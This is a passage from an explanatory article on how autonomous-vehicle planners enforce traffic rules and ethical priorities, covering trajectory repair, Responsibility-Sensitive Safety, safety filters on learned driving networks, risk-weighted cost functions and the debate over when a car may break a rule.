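
### Repairing a trajectory

Lin and colleagues' own method keeps as much of the planned trajectory as possible and changes only the rest. It relies on a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a combination of true and false statements that makes a logical formula true. The software works in five steps:

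1. A monitor finds the first moment at which the planned trajectory would break a rule.
2. The solver chooses which statements in the rule should become true, starting with those that seem easiest to change.
3. The software estimates the latest moment at which a manoeuvre such as full braking or full steering could still make them true. It leaves the trajectory unchanged up to that moment.
4. Reachability analysis computes a region containing every state the car could reach from there while meeting the chosen statements. If the region is empty, the solver excludes that choice and tries another.
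5. An optimiser looks for a smooth trajectory inside the region, and the software checks the result against the rule.

For example, a German rule requires a car to stand still for three seconds before a stop line. A trajectory satisfies the rule if the line is already behind the car, if the line stays ahead of it, if there is no stop sign, if a traffic light applies instead, or if the car has already made its stop. In a recorded scene, the car was due to cross the line illegally after 3.0 seconds. The solver first tried to satisfy the condition that the line is already behind the car, but no manoeuvre could achieve this. It then tried to keep the line ahead of the car. This was possible if the car braked by 2.4 seconds, so the repaired trajectory kept the first 2.4 seconds of the original and then stopped the car before the line.

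Lin and colleagues compared repair with two ways of planning the whole trajectory again, on 150 scenes from German motorways and intersections. The table gives the success rates, with the computing time for one example scene in brackets:

| Method | Safe distance and speed limit | Stop line | Giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 98.5% (127 ms) | 98.9% (88 ms) | 75.0% (193 ms) |
| Replanning by optimisation | 97.7% (1,708 ms) | 69.7% (699 ms) | 33.3% (2,401 ms) |
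| Replanning by testing candidates | 98.4% (1,408 ms) | 67.0% (218 ms) | 32.4% (1,812 ms) |

Repair took 114 milliseconds on average, and more than 96% of repairs took less than 200 milliseconds. On motorways, its advantage over the optimisation method was almost entirely speed. At intersections, it also succeeded more often, partly because the optimisation method used a crude, oversized outline of the area where the vehicles' paths cross. The trajectories to be repaired came from human drivers who had broken a rule, so the success rates might differ for a neural planner's mistakes.

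The software returns a repaired trajectory only after checking it, so repair gives the same guarantee as rejection. It can fail to find a repair that exists, because its approximations are imperfect. In some recorded scenes, the driver had waited so long that no lawful trajectory remained. Lin and colleagues suggest switching in such cases to minimum-violation planning, or to a fail-safe trajectory that keeps the car safe indefinitely.

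They also installed the method in a Volkswagen Multivan research vehicle whose planner did not explicitly include the encoded rules. The van stopped just before a marked line and stayed there for about five seconds instead of three, because processing the sensor data slowed the rest of the software.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A safety filter sits between the planner and the controls. It lets safe commands through and replaces unsafe ones. Some filters, including many based on control barrier functions, aim to keep the car inside what Zheng and colleagues call a control-invariant set. Every state in this set has at least one command that keeps the car inside it. A car that starts in the set therefore always has an acceptable command, as long as the filter's model of the situation is correct.

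Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules that can serve as such a filter. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye to turn the duty of care into mathematics. Its best-known formula gives the smallest safe gap to a vehicle ahead that is travelling in the same direction:

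d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v is the car's speed, v_f is the speed of the vehicle in front, and t is the car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case it allows for, in which the car accelerates at a throughout the response time and then brakes at only b, while the vehicle in front brakes at b_f, the hardest braking the model includes. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

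Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, so any example has to assume some. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, t is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and b_f is 8 m/s². The required gap is then:

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

If the car can count on braking at 6 m/s², the gap falls to 22 metres. The safe-distance formula of Maierhofer and colleagues required just under 7 metres at the same speed, because they assumed a faster reaction, no acceleration and much harder braking. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. But safe distances can be too conservative. If b_f were infinite, the car would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible.

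When the gap is too small, the car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule on a single-lane road never hits the vehicle in front, provided that vehicle doesn't reverse or brake harder than *b_f*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule both for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. On a road with several lanes, the situation counts as dangerous only if the sideways gap is also too small.

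This structure suits a filter, which calculates the highest acceleration it may allow with respect to each nearby vehicle and applies the lowest of these limits. The filter can still brake if every command from the planner would make the car go too fast.

Braking isn't always enough, however. Suppose a van cuts in from the right, and the car can avoid it only by steering left across a solid line into an empty lane. RSS includes the principle that a driver who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so. It requires a "legal" evasive manoeuvre if one exists, but its definition of "legal" doesn't mention traffic law and requires only that the manoeuvre stay within the model's acceleration limits and be initially compatible with the proper response to everyone else.

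Read literally, RSS therefore requires the car to cross the line. But RSS has no term for the line and doesn't specify whether a law against crossing it cancels the duty to avoid the van. Engineers have to add a rule to decide this, for example the four conditions that D'Amato and colleagues set for breaking the traffic code. If they made the line a hard constraint, the car would brake in its lane and hit the van.

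RSS can also give odd results when people use it to assign responsibility. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) describes a driver who helps someone else by departing from the proper response. RSS still counts this as a failure to respond properly.

### A filter on a trained network

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues added a filter to TFv6, a network that turns sensor data into driving commands, without changing its weights. The filter has five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the car's speed. Each rule limits steering or limits braking and acceleration. If a command breaks any of these limits, the filter replaces it with the nearest command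 that meets all five.

The red-light rule calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop at the line, √(2·b·d), where b is its braking deceleration and d is the distance left. It subtracts the current speed and divides the result by a scaling speed to get an upper limit between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car is 20 metres from the line at 15 m/s, b is 4 m/s² and the scaling speed is 5 m/s. The highest safe speed is 12.6 m/s and the limit is about −0.47. If the network outputs 0.2, which is gentle acceleration, the rule applies almost half braking instead. The limit is less strict when the software is less certain that the light is red.

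The researchers tested the guard in simulation on 100 routes with unfamiliar versions of rare hazards. With the guard, the car completed 81.3% of routes without a failure, up from 70.7% without it. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. The figures for the unguarded network came from a public leaderboard and those for the guarded network from the team's own runs, so differences between the runs may explain part of the gain.

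Along with the improvement, the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%. In another set of tests, with situations the network already handled well, the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%.

If the network plans a path into the oncoming lane and no command is acceptable, the guard stops the car. The guard can't find a better path because it only limits the network's commands. It also doesn't enforce traffic law in general: none of its five rules concerns lane markings, so it would let the car cross a solid line if the way was clear.

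A filter that checks only the next command may act too late. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that the action that made a violation unavoidable may have come many steps earlier. Retraining the controller could fix that action but cause new failures elsewhere. Their method uses the results of a failed safety proof to identify the situations in which the controller must behave differently. For one type of controller, it then changes the behaviour only in those situations.

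Another difficulty is choosing how cautious a filter should be. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes making it stricter when the network is less confident. In preliminary tests on small-scale cars, this filter matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter in familiar conditions and the safety of the strictest one in unfamiliar conditions.

The guarantees are strongest for physical limits such as stopping distance. Zheng and colleagues find that researchers mostly rely on testing rather than proof for situations that are unfamiliar or that the software might misinterpret.

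### Training for compliance

Dagda and colleagues tried to put the rules into the network itself. They encoded parts of the UK Highway Code as three checks, on suitable speed, following distance and giving way. After the model had learned by imitation, it proposed four commands for each training image, and the software predicted where each would take the car over a short time. A command scored 1 for each applicable check it passed and −1 for each it failed. The reward was the average of these scores, plus a bonus of up to 0.05 for the share of checks passed, minus a penalty for differing from the demonstrator's command. Training then made the commands with higher rewards more likely.

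The overall pass rate rose from 92.9% to 97.6% with the best training method. Average scores on each check, from −1 for always failing to 1 for always passing, changed as follows:

| Check | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | About 0.80 |
| Giving way | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The model also stopped driving too fast on ice. Following distance remained difficult, probably because it depends on what the vehicle in front does as well as on the car's own speed. The model was scored on about 3,600 simulated images and did not drive the car through the scenes. The tests used the same checks as the reward, and the check on giving way only required the car to start slowing down, so a perfect score doesn't mean every pedestrian would have crossed safely.

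This kind of training does not guarantee that the planner will follow the rules in a new scene. The network always produces a command, and no later step rejects it. The reward also gives every check equal weight, so no rule overrides another. If a command could pass either the check on giving way or the one on following distance, but not both, each choice would earn 0.025, and the choice would depend on the penalty for differing from the demonstrator.

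A network can also learn compliance from better examples. Smirnova and colleagues added hard rules to their eight standard planners, such as braking before a stop line, and collected the best successful drives. They then trained one of the learned planners, PlanT-2, on those drives and gave it the signs as an input. This allows a direct comparison between imposing rules while the car drives and teaching them beforehand:

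| Version of PlanT-2 | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 29.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| With hard rules added | 82.6% | 98.0% | 79.6% | 38.8% | 67.3% |
| Trained on lawful drives | 57.2% | 96.2% | 90.8% | 58.4% | 72.3% |

Hard rules worked better than training for giving way, where braking is often enough, but training worked better for obstacles and prohibited routes, perhaps because the car has to find another path. The trained planner obeyed the sign in 96.6% of scenes, and in most of the scenes it failed, it obeyed the sign but didn't reach its destination. When the researchers hid the signs' identities, its score on a sample of scenes fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, which confirms that it was responding to the signs.

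The planners received perfect information about each sign, so the results leave out perception errors. Because each scene was built around one rule, the benchmark doesn't systematically test what a trained network does when two rules conflict, which is when it would need an override rule.

### From prototypes to deployed cars

All these results come from simulations, recorded traffic, small-scale cars and one research van. Waymo's driverless taxis also use a separate layer of onboard software to verify the trajectories that a learned model generates, according to the company's 2025 account. Waymo doesn't say whether that layer checks that the trajectories comply with traffic law, so its account is not evidence that any of the methods above works on public roads.

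### What the log has to contain

After an override, engineers need to find out whether the rule was wrong, the software misread the scene, or the network proposed something dangerous. A recording of the car's movements can't separate these causes. In the red-light example, it would show only that the car braked. To explain why, the log also needs:

- the command the network proposed and the one the car carried out
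- the speed, distance and light colour that the software used, with its confidence in the colour
- the limit from each rule, including those that didn't affect the result
- the software version and settings, such as the assumed braking

If video later shows that the light was green, engineers can use the logged colour and confidence to identify a perception error. If the light was red and the distance correct, they can repeat the calculation. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues designed their guard to make the same correction whenever the scene is the same, and to make each correction traceable to a rule. But the guard keeps an obstacle in memory when it briefly disappears from view, so a replay will give the same result only if the log includes that memory or the preceding moments.

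Other methods need different records. A planner that rejects trajectories should log the discarded ones and the rule each one broke, because the chosen trajectory alone doesn't show whether a lawful alternative was available. A repair system should log the original trajectory, the predicted movements of other vehicles and each attempt by the solver. Lin and colleagues note that their solver's attempted statements help explain why a repair failed.

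When a network has learned to follow the rules in training, there is no separate override to log. The model that Dagda and colleagues trained writes an explanation with each command, but separate parts of the network produce the explanation and the command. The model learned to write explanations by imitating reference texts, so an explanation may sound right without being the reason for the command. Engineers can store the inputs and the exact version of the network and rerun the network later, which should reproduce the command but won't identify the rule behind it.

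## How are ethical priorities written into a planner?

Engineers encoding a traffic rule can start from the text of the law, but a moral principle such as "protect the most vulnerable" has no official wording. Engineers therefore have to decide what to measure as well as how strictly to apply the principle.

### Duties, costs and rankings

Gerdes and Thornton match two traditions in moral philosophy to two tools that planners already use. In deontological ethics, an act is wrong if it breaks a duty, and a duty can become a hard constraint, such as never choosing a path that hits a pedestrian. In consequentialism, an act is right or wrong depending on its results, which a planner can weigh against each other in a cost function.

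A huge penalty is a poor substitute for a constraint because making one cost many orders of magnitude larger than the others can destabilise the optimisation and produce abrupt or extreme commands. This is one reason Gerdes and Thornton make collision avoidance a constraint, which the car must meet however sharply it has to steer.

Duties can conflict, so the planner also needs to rank them. Gerdes and Thornton model their ranking on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The car's highest priority is to avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then other objects. Each constraint gets a slack variable, which lets the planner violate the constraint at a penalty, and more important constraints carry higher penalties.

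This ranking requires the car to recognise types of object but not to predict injuries. The ranking can therefore give a worse overall result, for example by causing serious damage to property to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that society might accept this in return for a clear priority on human life.

Weights can also reflect a vehicle's role, an idea drawn from virtue ethics. An automated taxi might put more weight on passengers' comfort, while an automated ambulance might keep a wider margin around pedestrians.

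Researchers have since cited *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Pan and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the same group, as an example of the deontological approach. Thornton's 2018 thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, also describes a speed controller for approaching a pedestrian who might cross. The controller sets the car's acceleration according to the estimated probability that the pedestrian will cross. Thornton tested it in real time on an experimental car on a closed course.

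### Estimating the harm to each person

A planner that weighs consequences needs a number for the harm each person might suffer. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a way to calculate it. They work at the Technical University of Munich, and the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023. For every trajectory and every road user, their planner calculates:

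R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is the estimated harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The result, called risk, is that person's expected harm.

To find p, a neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and how far they might stray from it. The planner then calculates how likely they are to be where the car will be. The harm depends mainly on Δv, the sudden change in speed that the collision would cause:

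Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of the two parties, A and B, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root gives their relative speed, and the lighter party's velocity changes more. The second equation converts Δv into the probability of an injury rated 3 ("serious") or higher on a standard medical scale. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to US crash records, separately for people in vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle hit.

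Suppose a 1,520 kg car has a 1% chance of hitting a stationary 80 kg pedestrian. The coefficients are invented: c₀ is 4 and c₁ is 0.3 for the pedestrian, c₀ is 6 and c₁ is 0.25 for the car's occupants, and c_area is 0.

| Person and speed of the car | Δv | H | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, car at 10 m/s | 9.5 m/s | 0.24 | 0.0024 |
| Pedestrian, car at 5 m/s | 4.75 m/s | 0.07 | 0.0007 |
| Car's occupants, car at 10 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.003 | 0.00003 |

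Halving the speed cuts the pedestrian's risk by about 70%, even if the collision is just as likely. A planner that counted only the risk to the car's occupants would have almost no reason to slow down.

The planner repeats this calculation for each moment of the trajectory and keeps the highest value, because adding the values would count the same possible collision many times.

These estimates are rough. Geisslinger's later thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), points out that the car doesn't know how many people are in another vehicle, where they are sitting or what safety equipment it has. p covers only uncertainty about where other people will move, not errors in detecting them or in locating the car itself. The prediction network also assigns some probability to places where a vehicle couldn't drive, which makes collisions on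 the road seem less likely than they are.

In simulation, the car suffered much more harm relative to other road users than the predicted risks implied, mainly because it also hit fixed objects and the edge of the road. Gerdes and Thornton doubt that detailed injury calculations help much when the car can't be sure what the objects around it are. The formula is probably good enough to show that a pedestrian is in more danger than a driver, but not to choose between two pedestrians.

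### The helmet problem

A more accurate injury model would create a different problem. Gerdes and Thornton describe an example from the transport researcher Noah Goodall, in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive. If H is 0.3 for that rider and 0.5 for the other, a planner that minimises expected harm hits the rider with the helmet.

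Wearing a helmet therefore makes that rider a target. If motorcyclists knew this, some might stop wearing helmets, and more of them would be badly hurt in ordinary crashes. A planner designed to hit the car with better crash protection would likewise penalise people who had paid for a safer car.

The calculation is correct for one crash, but it omits the policy's effect on people's behavior. Engineers could try to add that effect to the cost function, although it would be hard to estimate. A simpler solution is to leave individual precautions, such as helmets, out of the model. Gerdes and Thornton's ranking does this by using only broad categories of road user, and the harm formula of Geisslinger and colleagues has no input for helmets.

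The formula distinguishes people in vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists, which can shift risk towards people who have more protection. Geisslinger and colleagues defend this by arguing that cars and trucks cause most of the danger on the road, so the people using them have a special responsibility to protect others. The same argument wouldn't justify steering towards a rider with a helmet instead of one without, because a helmet doesn't endanger anyone else.

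### Several principles in one cost function

The Munich planner generates many trajectories and calculates the risks of each. It then sorts them by validity, checking whether the car can physically drive them, whether they avoid collisions and whether their risk is below a set maximum. If any trajectories are valid, it picks the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and progress. If none is valid, it picks the one with the lowest risk cost alone, so the limit on risk works as an override rule.

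The risk cost combines four principles. In the form given in the thesis, it is:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B/n)·J_R

Each w is a weight, and n is the number of individual risks in the calculation. The terms are:

- J_B, the Bayes principle, is the average risk. Minimising it is a utilitarian aim.
- J_E, the equality principle, is the average difference between the risks of each pair of people.
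- J_M, the maximin principle, is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is. The planner raises it to a power of at least 1 to bring it closer in size to the other terms.
- J_R, the responsibility principle, adds up each person's risk multiplied by their share of responsibility for the danger, which can be anything from 0 up to just below 1.

The formula subtracts J_R, so the risk to people who cause a danger counts for less. If a cyclist's share of responsibility is 0.3, the Bayes term counts only 70% of the cyclist's risk. The share must stay below 1 so that the formula never rewards putting a responsible person in more danger.

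To assign responsibility, the planner computes everywhere a road user could lawfully go. If a possible collision lies outside that area, for example because a cyclist would have to run a red light to get there, the planner assigns responsibility to the cyclist. Motor vehicles always carry a small share of the responsibility because of their mass. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the exact shares for different violations to future research. They also concede that the planner can't distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is running for their life.

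The thesis uses three imaginary choices to explain why one principle isn't enough. In each choice, two people face different chances of harm, and lower scores are better:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Bayes | Equality | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 50% chance of 1.0 | No risk | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1B | 50% chance of 0.6 | 50% chance of 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2A | Certain 1.0 | Certain 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
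| 2B | 10% chance of 0.1 | No risk | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3A | Certain 0.6 | Certain 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3B | 50% chance of 1.0 | 50% chance of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 |

The Bayes principle alone favours 1A, which puts all the risk on one person. The equality principle alone favours 2A, where both people are certain to suffer the worst possible harm, over 2B, where the risk is tiny but unequal. With equal weights on the three principles, the combined cost favours 1B and 2B. In the third choice it favours 3A, even though the Bayes and equality principles both favour 3B, because the options differ much more on maximin.

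### Results from 2,000 simulated scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which didn't account for risk. They ran all three in 2,000 scenes from CommonRoad, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. The ethical planner weighted the principles equally, except for responsibility, which was left out because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and couldn't react to the car.

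In a comparison of the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the standard planner produced the highest risks for every group. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed other people to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

The thesis repeats the comparison with weights from a survey and adds up the harm from all the simulated collisions:

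| Planner | The car itself | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The total is the sum of the first two columns, because "all other road users" already includes pedestrians and cyclists.

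Even the selfish planner cut total harm by almost half, so most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one lowered the total by only 2%, but it changed who was harmed. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists fell by 56%, while harm to the self-driving car rose by about 6%. Subtracting harm to pedestrians and cyclists from harm to all other road users shows that harm to people in other vehicles also rose, from 3.16 to 4.23.

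The case for combining the principles is weaker. The Bayes principle alone did better than the mixture for the car, for other road users as a whole, and in total. It did only slightly worse for pedestrians and cyclists. Maximin alone was almost as bad as ignoring risk, probably because it disregards how likely each harm is.

Small differences in the table could be due to chance, since the 2,000 scenes produced few collisions. The original paper, which used equal weights, found that harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The totals also don't predict crash rates on real roads, because many of the scenes were deliberately difficult and the other vehicles couldn't react. One might slowly drive into the back of the self-driving car, for example.

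The limit on acceptable risk had a larger effect on total harm than the choice between the ethical and selfish planners. In one scene, the car was following a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. It overtook when there was no limit and stayed behind when the limit was one in ten million. Across all the scenes, total harm under the ethical planner changed as follows:

| Maximum acceptable risk | Total harm |
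|---|---|
| No limit | 15.21 |
| 0.001 | 14.13 |
| 0.0001 | 13.32 |
| 0.00001 | 12.00 |
| 0.000001 | 12.73 |

Geisslinger suggests that the strictest limit did worse because a car that slows down or stops can cause more accidents when the traffic around it doesn't respond. Neither the paper nor the thesis specifies what the limit should be on a real road. Geisslinger and colleagues want society to decide how much risk it will accept in exchange for mobility.

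### Can the principles work together?

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) is a two-page comment on the Munich planner, published in the same journal. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises the objections in this debate, including that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles may directly conflict in certain situations.

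Maximin illustrates both problems. The planner's version draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who used the idea to choose a society's basic institutions, so using it to choose a single manoeuvre needs a separate justification. Maximin also gives a different result from the Bayes principle in two of the three imaginary choices above.

The thesis shows that such conflicts also arise in simulated driving. Geisslinger compared the trajectories the car would have chosen under the Bayes, equality and maximin principles. The trajectories were usually close together, but every pair of principles had some scenes where the car's planned positions after two seconds were more than 10 metres apart on average. Maximin differed most from the others.

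Geisslinger sees these conflicts as a reason to combine the principles, because each one used alone can lead to a decision that most people would reject. In the thesis, Geisslinger presents the planner as an engineering improvement and doesn't claim it gives a perfect answer in every case. The argument for combining the principles doesn't justify any particular set of weights, and the weights determine which principle prevails in a conflict.

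### Risk from other people's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues raise a different objection, that existing planners, including the Munich one, estimate risk only from the self-driving car's own point of view. For example, the car might overtake another vehicle through the other driver's blind spot and then cut in. The car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and calculates a low risk, but the other driver is surprised and may feel in danger.

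The Munich planner's harm formula gives a pedestrian and a driver different values for the same collision, so it is too strong to say, as they also do, that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. The planner does leave out how uncertain other people are about what the car will do next.

Their own planner uses model predictive control (MPC) to balance progress against one of three risk costs:

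- The egoistic cost, J_e, is the risk of colliding with other road users as the car estimates it.
- The altruistic cost, J_a, is the risk of the same collisions from the other road users' points of view, given what they can probably predict about the car.
- The collective cost is the average of the two, J_c = (J_e + J_a)/2.

Tolksdorf and colleagues used 683 CommonRoad scenes of T-junctions, merging traffic and a US highway. They ran each scene seven times, once with the egoistic cost and then with each of the other two costs at three levels of uncertainty about the car's movements.

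Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and increased the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making other people much safer than the collective planner did.

At one T-junction, the egoistic planner turned left before an approaching vehicle arrived, while the other two waited for it to pass. In a merging scene, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well. When they couldn't, it slowed down and took a larger gap behind. This extra caution reduced the average distance travelled at the T-junctions only slightly, from 52.3 metres with the egoistic cost function to between 51.7 and 52.0 metres with the collective one.

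These percentages measure risk as the planner estimates it, not injuries. The researchers set other people's uncertainty about the car's movements by hand because models of how people predict a self-driving car are still at an early stage. The simulated road users also didn't react to the car. The study shows that a planner can lower the risk to others by slightly raising the risk to its own car, but it doesn't show that real drivers would be safer or feel safer.

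### Whose values?

Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that self-driving cars should minimise overall risk but preferred a car that put their own safety first. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to build planners that favour passengers, and someone else may have to set the priorities.

One option is to ask the public. The Moral Machine, an online survey published in 2018, collected 40 million responses from 233 countries and territories to imaginary dilemmas in which a self-driving car had to choose whom to save. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews the debate that followed, including a 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who also wrote the comment on the Munich planner.

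The survey found that people strongly preferred to save the larger group. Their choices also depended on the victims' age, gender and social status. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the psychologists behind the survey, has said that the team included social status to show the limits of using such surveys to make policy.

People's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. The Moral Machine forced people to choose one side. In a study with fewer than 1,000 participants, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray also let participants choose to treat both sides equally. With that option, the share who preferred to save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%.

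Researchers disagree about whether most participants in one study preferred to save the larger group. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% preferred to save more lives and 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer checked the supplementary data and concludes that 81.6% chose equal treatment and 17.9% preferred to save more lives. If Hölzer is right, Paulo and Kirchmair lose important evidence that most people think it right to protect the larger group, which they call perhaps the book's most important finding.

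Hölzer raises other objections to using these answers. Surveys record what people think, which doesn't establish what a car ought to do. Preferences vary between cultures, and too few people in African countries took part for the Moral Machine to identify a distinct group there. Current cars also can't reliably detect a person's age, gender or status, and can't always count how many people are in front of them.

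Paulo and Kirchmair want policymakers to combine public preferences with established moral theories instead of automatically following majority opinion. Policymakers would first remove preferences that result from bias or poor survey design. The better a policy fits both the remaining preferences and the theories, the more support it has. Hölzer welcomes the use of public opinion but finds that Paulo and Kirchmair largely leave open how to balance it against moral theory. Hölzer recommends that a car facing an unavoidable crash brake by default instead of swerving.

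A German government ethics commission took a different approach in 2017 and started from principles. Geisslinger summarises its main requirements for a planner:

- Engineers should design the system so that dilemmas don't arise.
- Protecting people has priority over protecting animals and property.
- The car must not count lives against each other or sacrifice bystanders.
- The car must not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age or gender, which some laws on automated vehicles now also forbid.

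The commission therefore rejects some of the preferences that the Moral Machine recorded, however many people hold them. Geisslinger argues that a planner can minimise total harm without violating the commission's ban on counting lives, because it acts before anyone knows who will be hurt. On this view, programming a car to reduce casualties is at least defensible if it lowers every road user's risk equally.

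Geisslinger concludes that the Munich planner meets this condition, but the simulation results give reason for doubt because some groups benefited more than others. Compared with the standard planner, the ethical one cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 81%, to people in other vehicles by 51% and to the car itself by 23%.

Geisslinger also ran a survey that left out personal characteristics. Participants answered nine questions as outside observers, each time choosing between two options like those in the table above. From 247 usable sets of answers, Geisslinger calculated average weights of 53.5% for Bayes, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. Some combination of the three principles could account for all nine answers from 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% if the answers had been random.

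About 80% of the participants were men, and most were German and in their twenties. Answers varied widely, especially on maximin. Geisslinger calls the average a compromise, not a consensus, and suggests that a future survey ask people which settings they could accept, even if they would have chosen others. The questions used probabilities such as 70% or 80%, whereas the average risk to the car in the simulations was about 0.00003. People who would trade a little equality for less total harm at high probabilities might choose differently when every risk is that small.

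## Should the car obey the rule or minimise expected harm?

A planner that only minimised expected harm would cross a solid line or drive onto the pavement whenever it estimated that doing so would reduce harm, while one that only obeyed the traffic code might hit a pedestrian it could have avoided by swerving across an empty lane. The main proposals avoid pure harm minimisation but differ over who decides when the car may depart from a rule. Under strict compliance, legislators write every exception in advance. Under a narrow override, the car may break a rule only to deal with an imminent collision. Under a third proposal, governments define the car's objective mathematically, and the car may depart from a rule when doing so serves that objective better.

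### The case for strict compliance

If a car always follows the traffic code, other people can predict what it will do without knowing anything about its software. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, oppose strict compliance but accept that predictability matters. If people expect automated cars to stop at every red light, sometimes driving through one arguably fails to show them reasonable consideration.

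Strict compliance also keeps decisions about road safety with legislators. When a city lowers a speed limit, human drivers may ignore the new signs, but a compliant fleet slows down as soon as its software has the new limit. D'Amato and colleagues argue on these grounds that cars should obey explicit rules outside emergencies. Compliance gives policymakers a more effective tool than they have with human drivers, and it preserves some human oversight of the cars. If each developer chose which laws its cars followed, the public would have little say and might not know about the choice.

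Speeding is a good test of these arguments. In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, asked whether automated cars should ever exceed the speed limit. Reed and colleagues reviewed the 178 responses to its consultation. Opponents of any speeding argued that limits already reflect reaction times and the energy of a crash, and that any tolerance would become the new limit. They said human drivers get some leeway because older speedometers were inaccurate and people's attention lapses, and that neither reason applies to a car that measures its speed continuously. They also argued that the car should not begin a manoeuvre that requires speeding, or should abandon it if already under way.

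*My Car Broke the Law*, a post from the Michigan Technology Law Review, describes a case where speeding may be safer than obeying the limit. A car joining a crowded highway can enter the only safe gap by exceeding the limit by 1 mph. If it must never speed, it might brake hard instead and surprise the driver behind. The post proposes a tolerance like the one British police generally use, which is 10% of the limit plus 2 mph. In a 30 mph zone, that would allow 35 mph, at which a car carries about 36% more kinetic energy. A tolerance meant for a brief merge could therefore make an ordinary city crash considerably worse, unless the rule also restricted when the car could use it. Some respondents to the Law Commission suggested a maximum duration of 5 or 10 seconds.

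A car that strictly obeys the law can still use the exceptions written into it, such as the British one for passing a stationary vehicle. The weakness of strict compliance is in emergencies that the law makes no exception for. Its defenders can reply that such emergencies are rare, and that software allowed to break a rule will sometimes break it by mistake. That reply is much less convincing when the car's sensors clearly detect both a pedestrian ahead and an empty lane beside the car.

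### The narrow override

D'Amato and colleagues designed their principles for that kind of emergency. They number them from 0:

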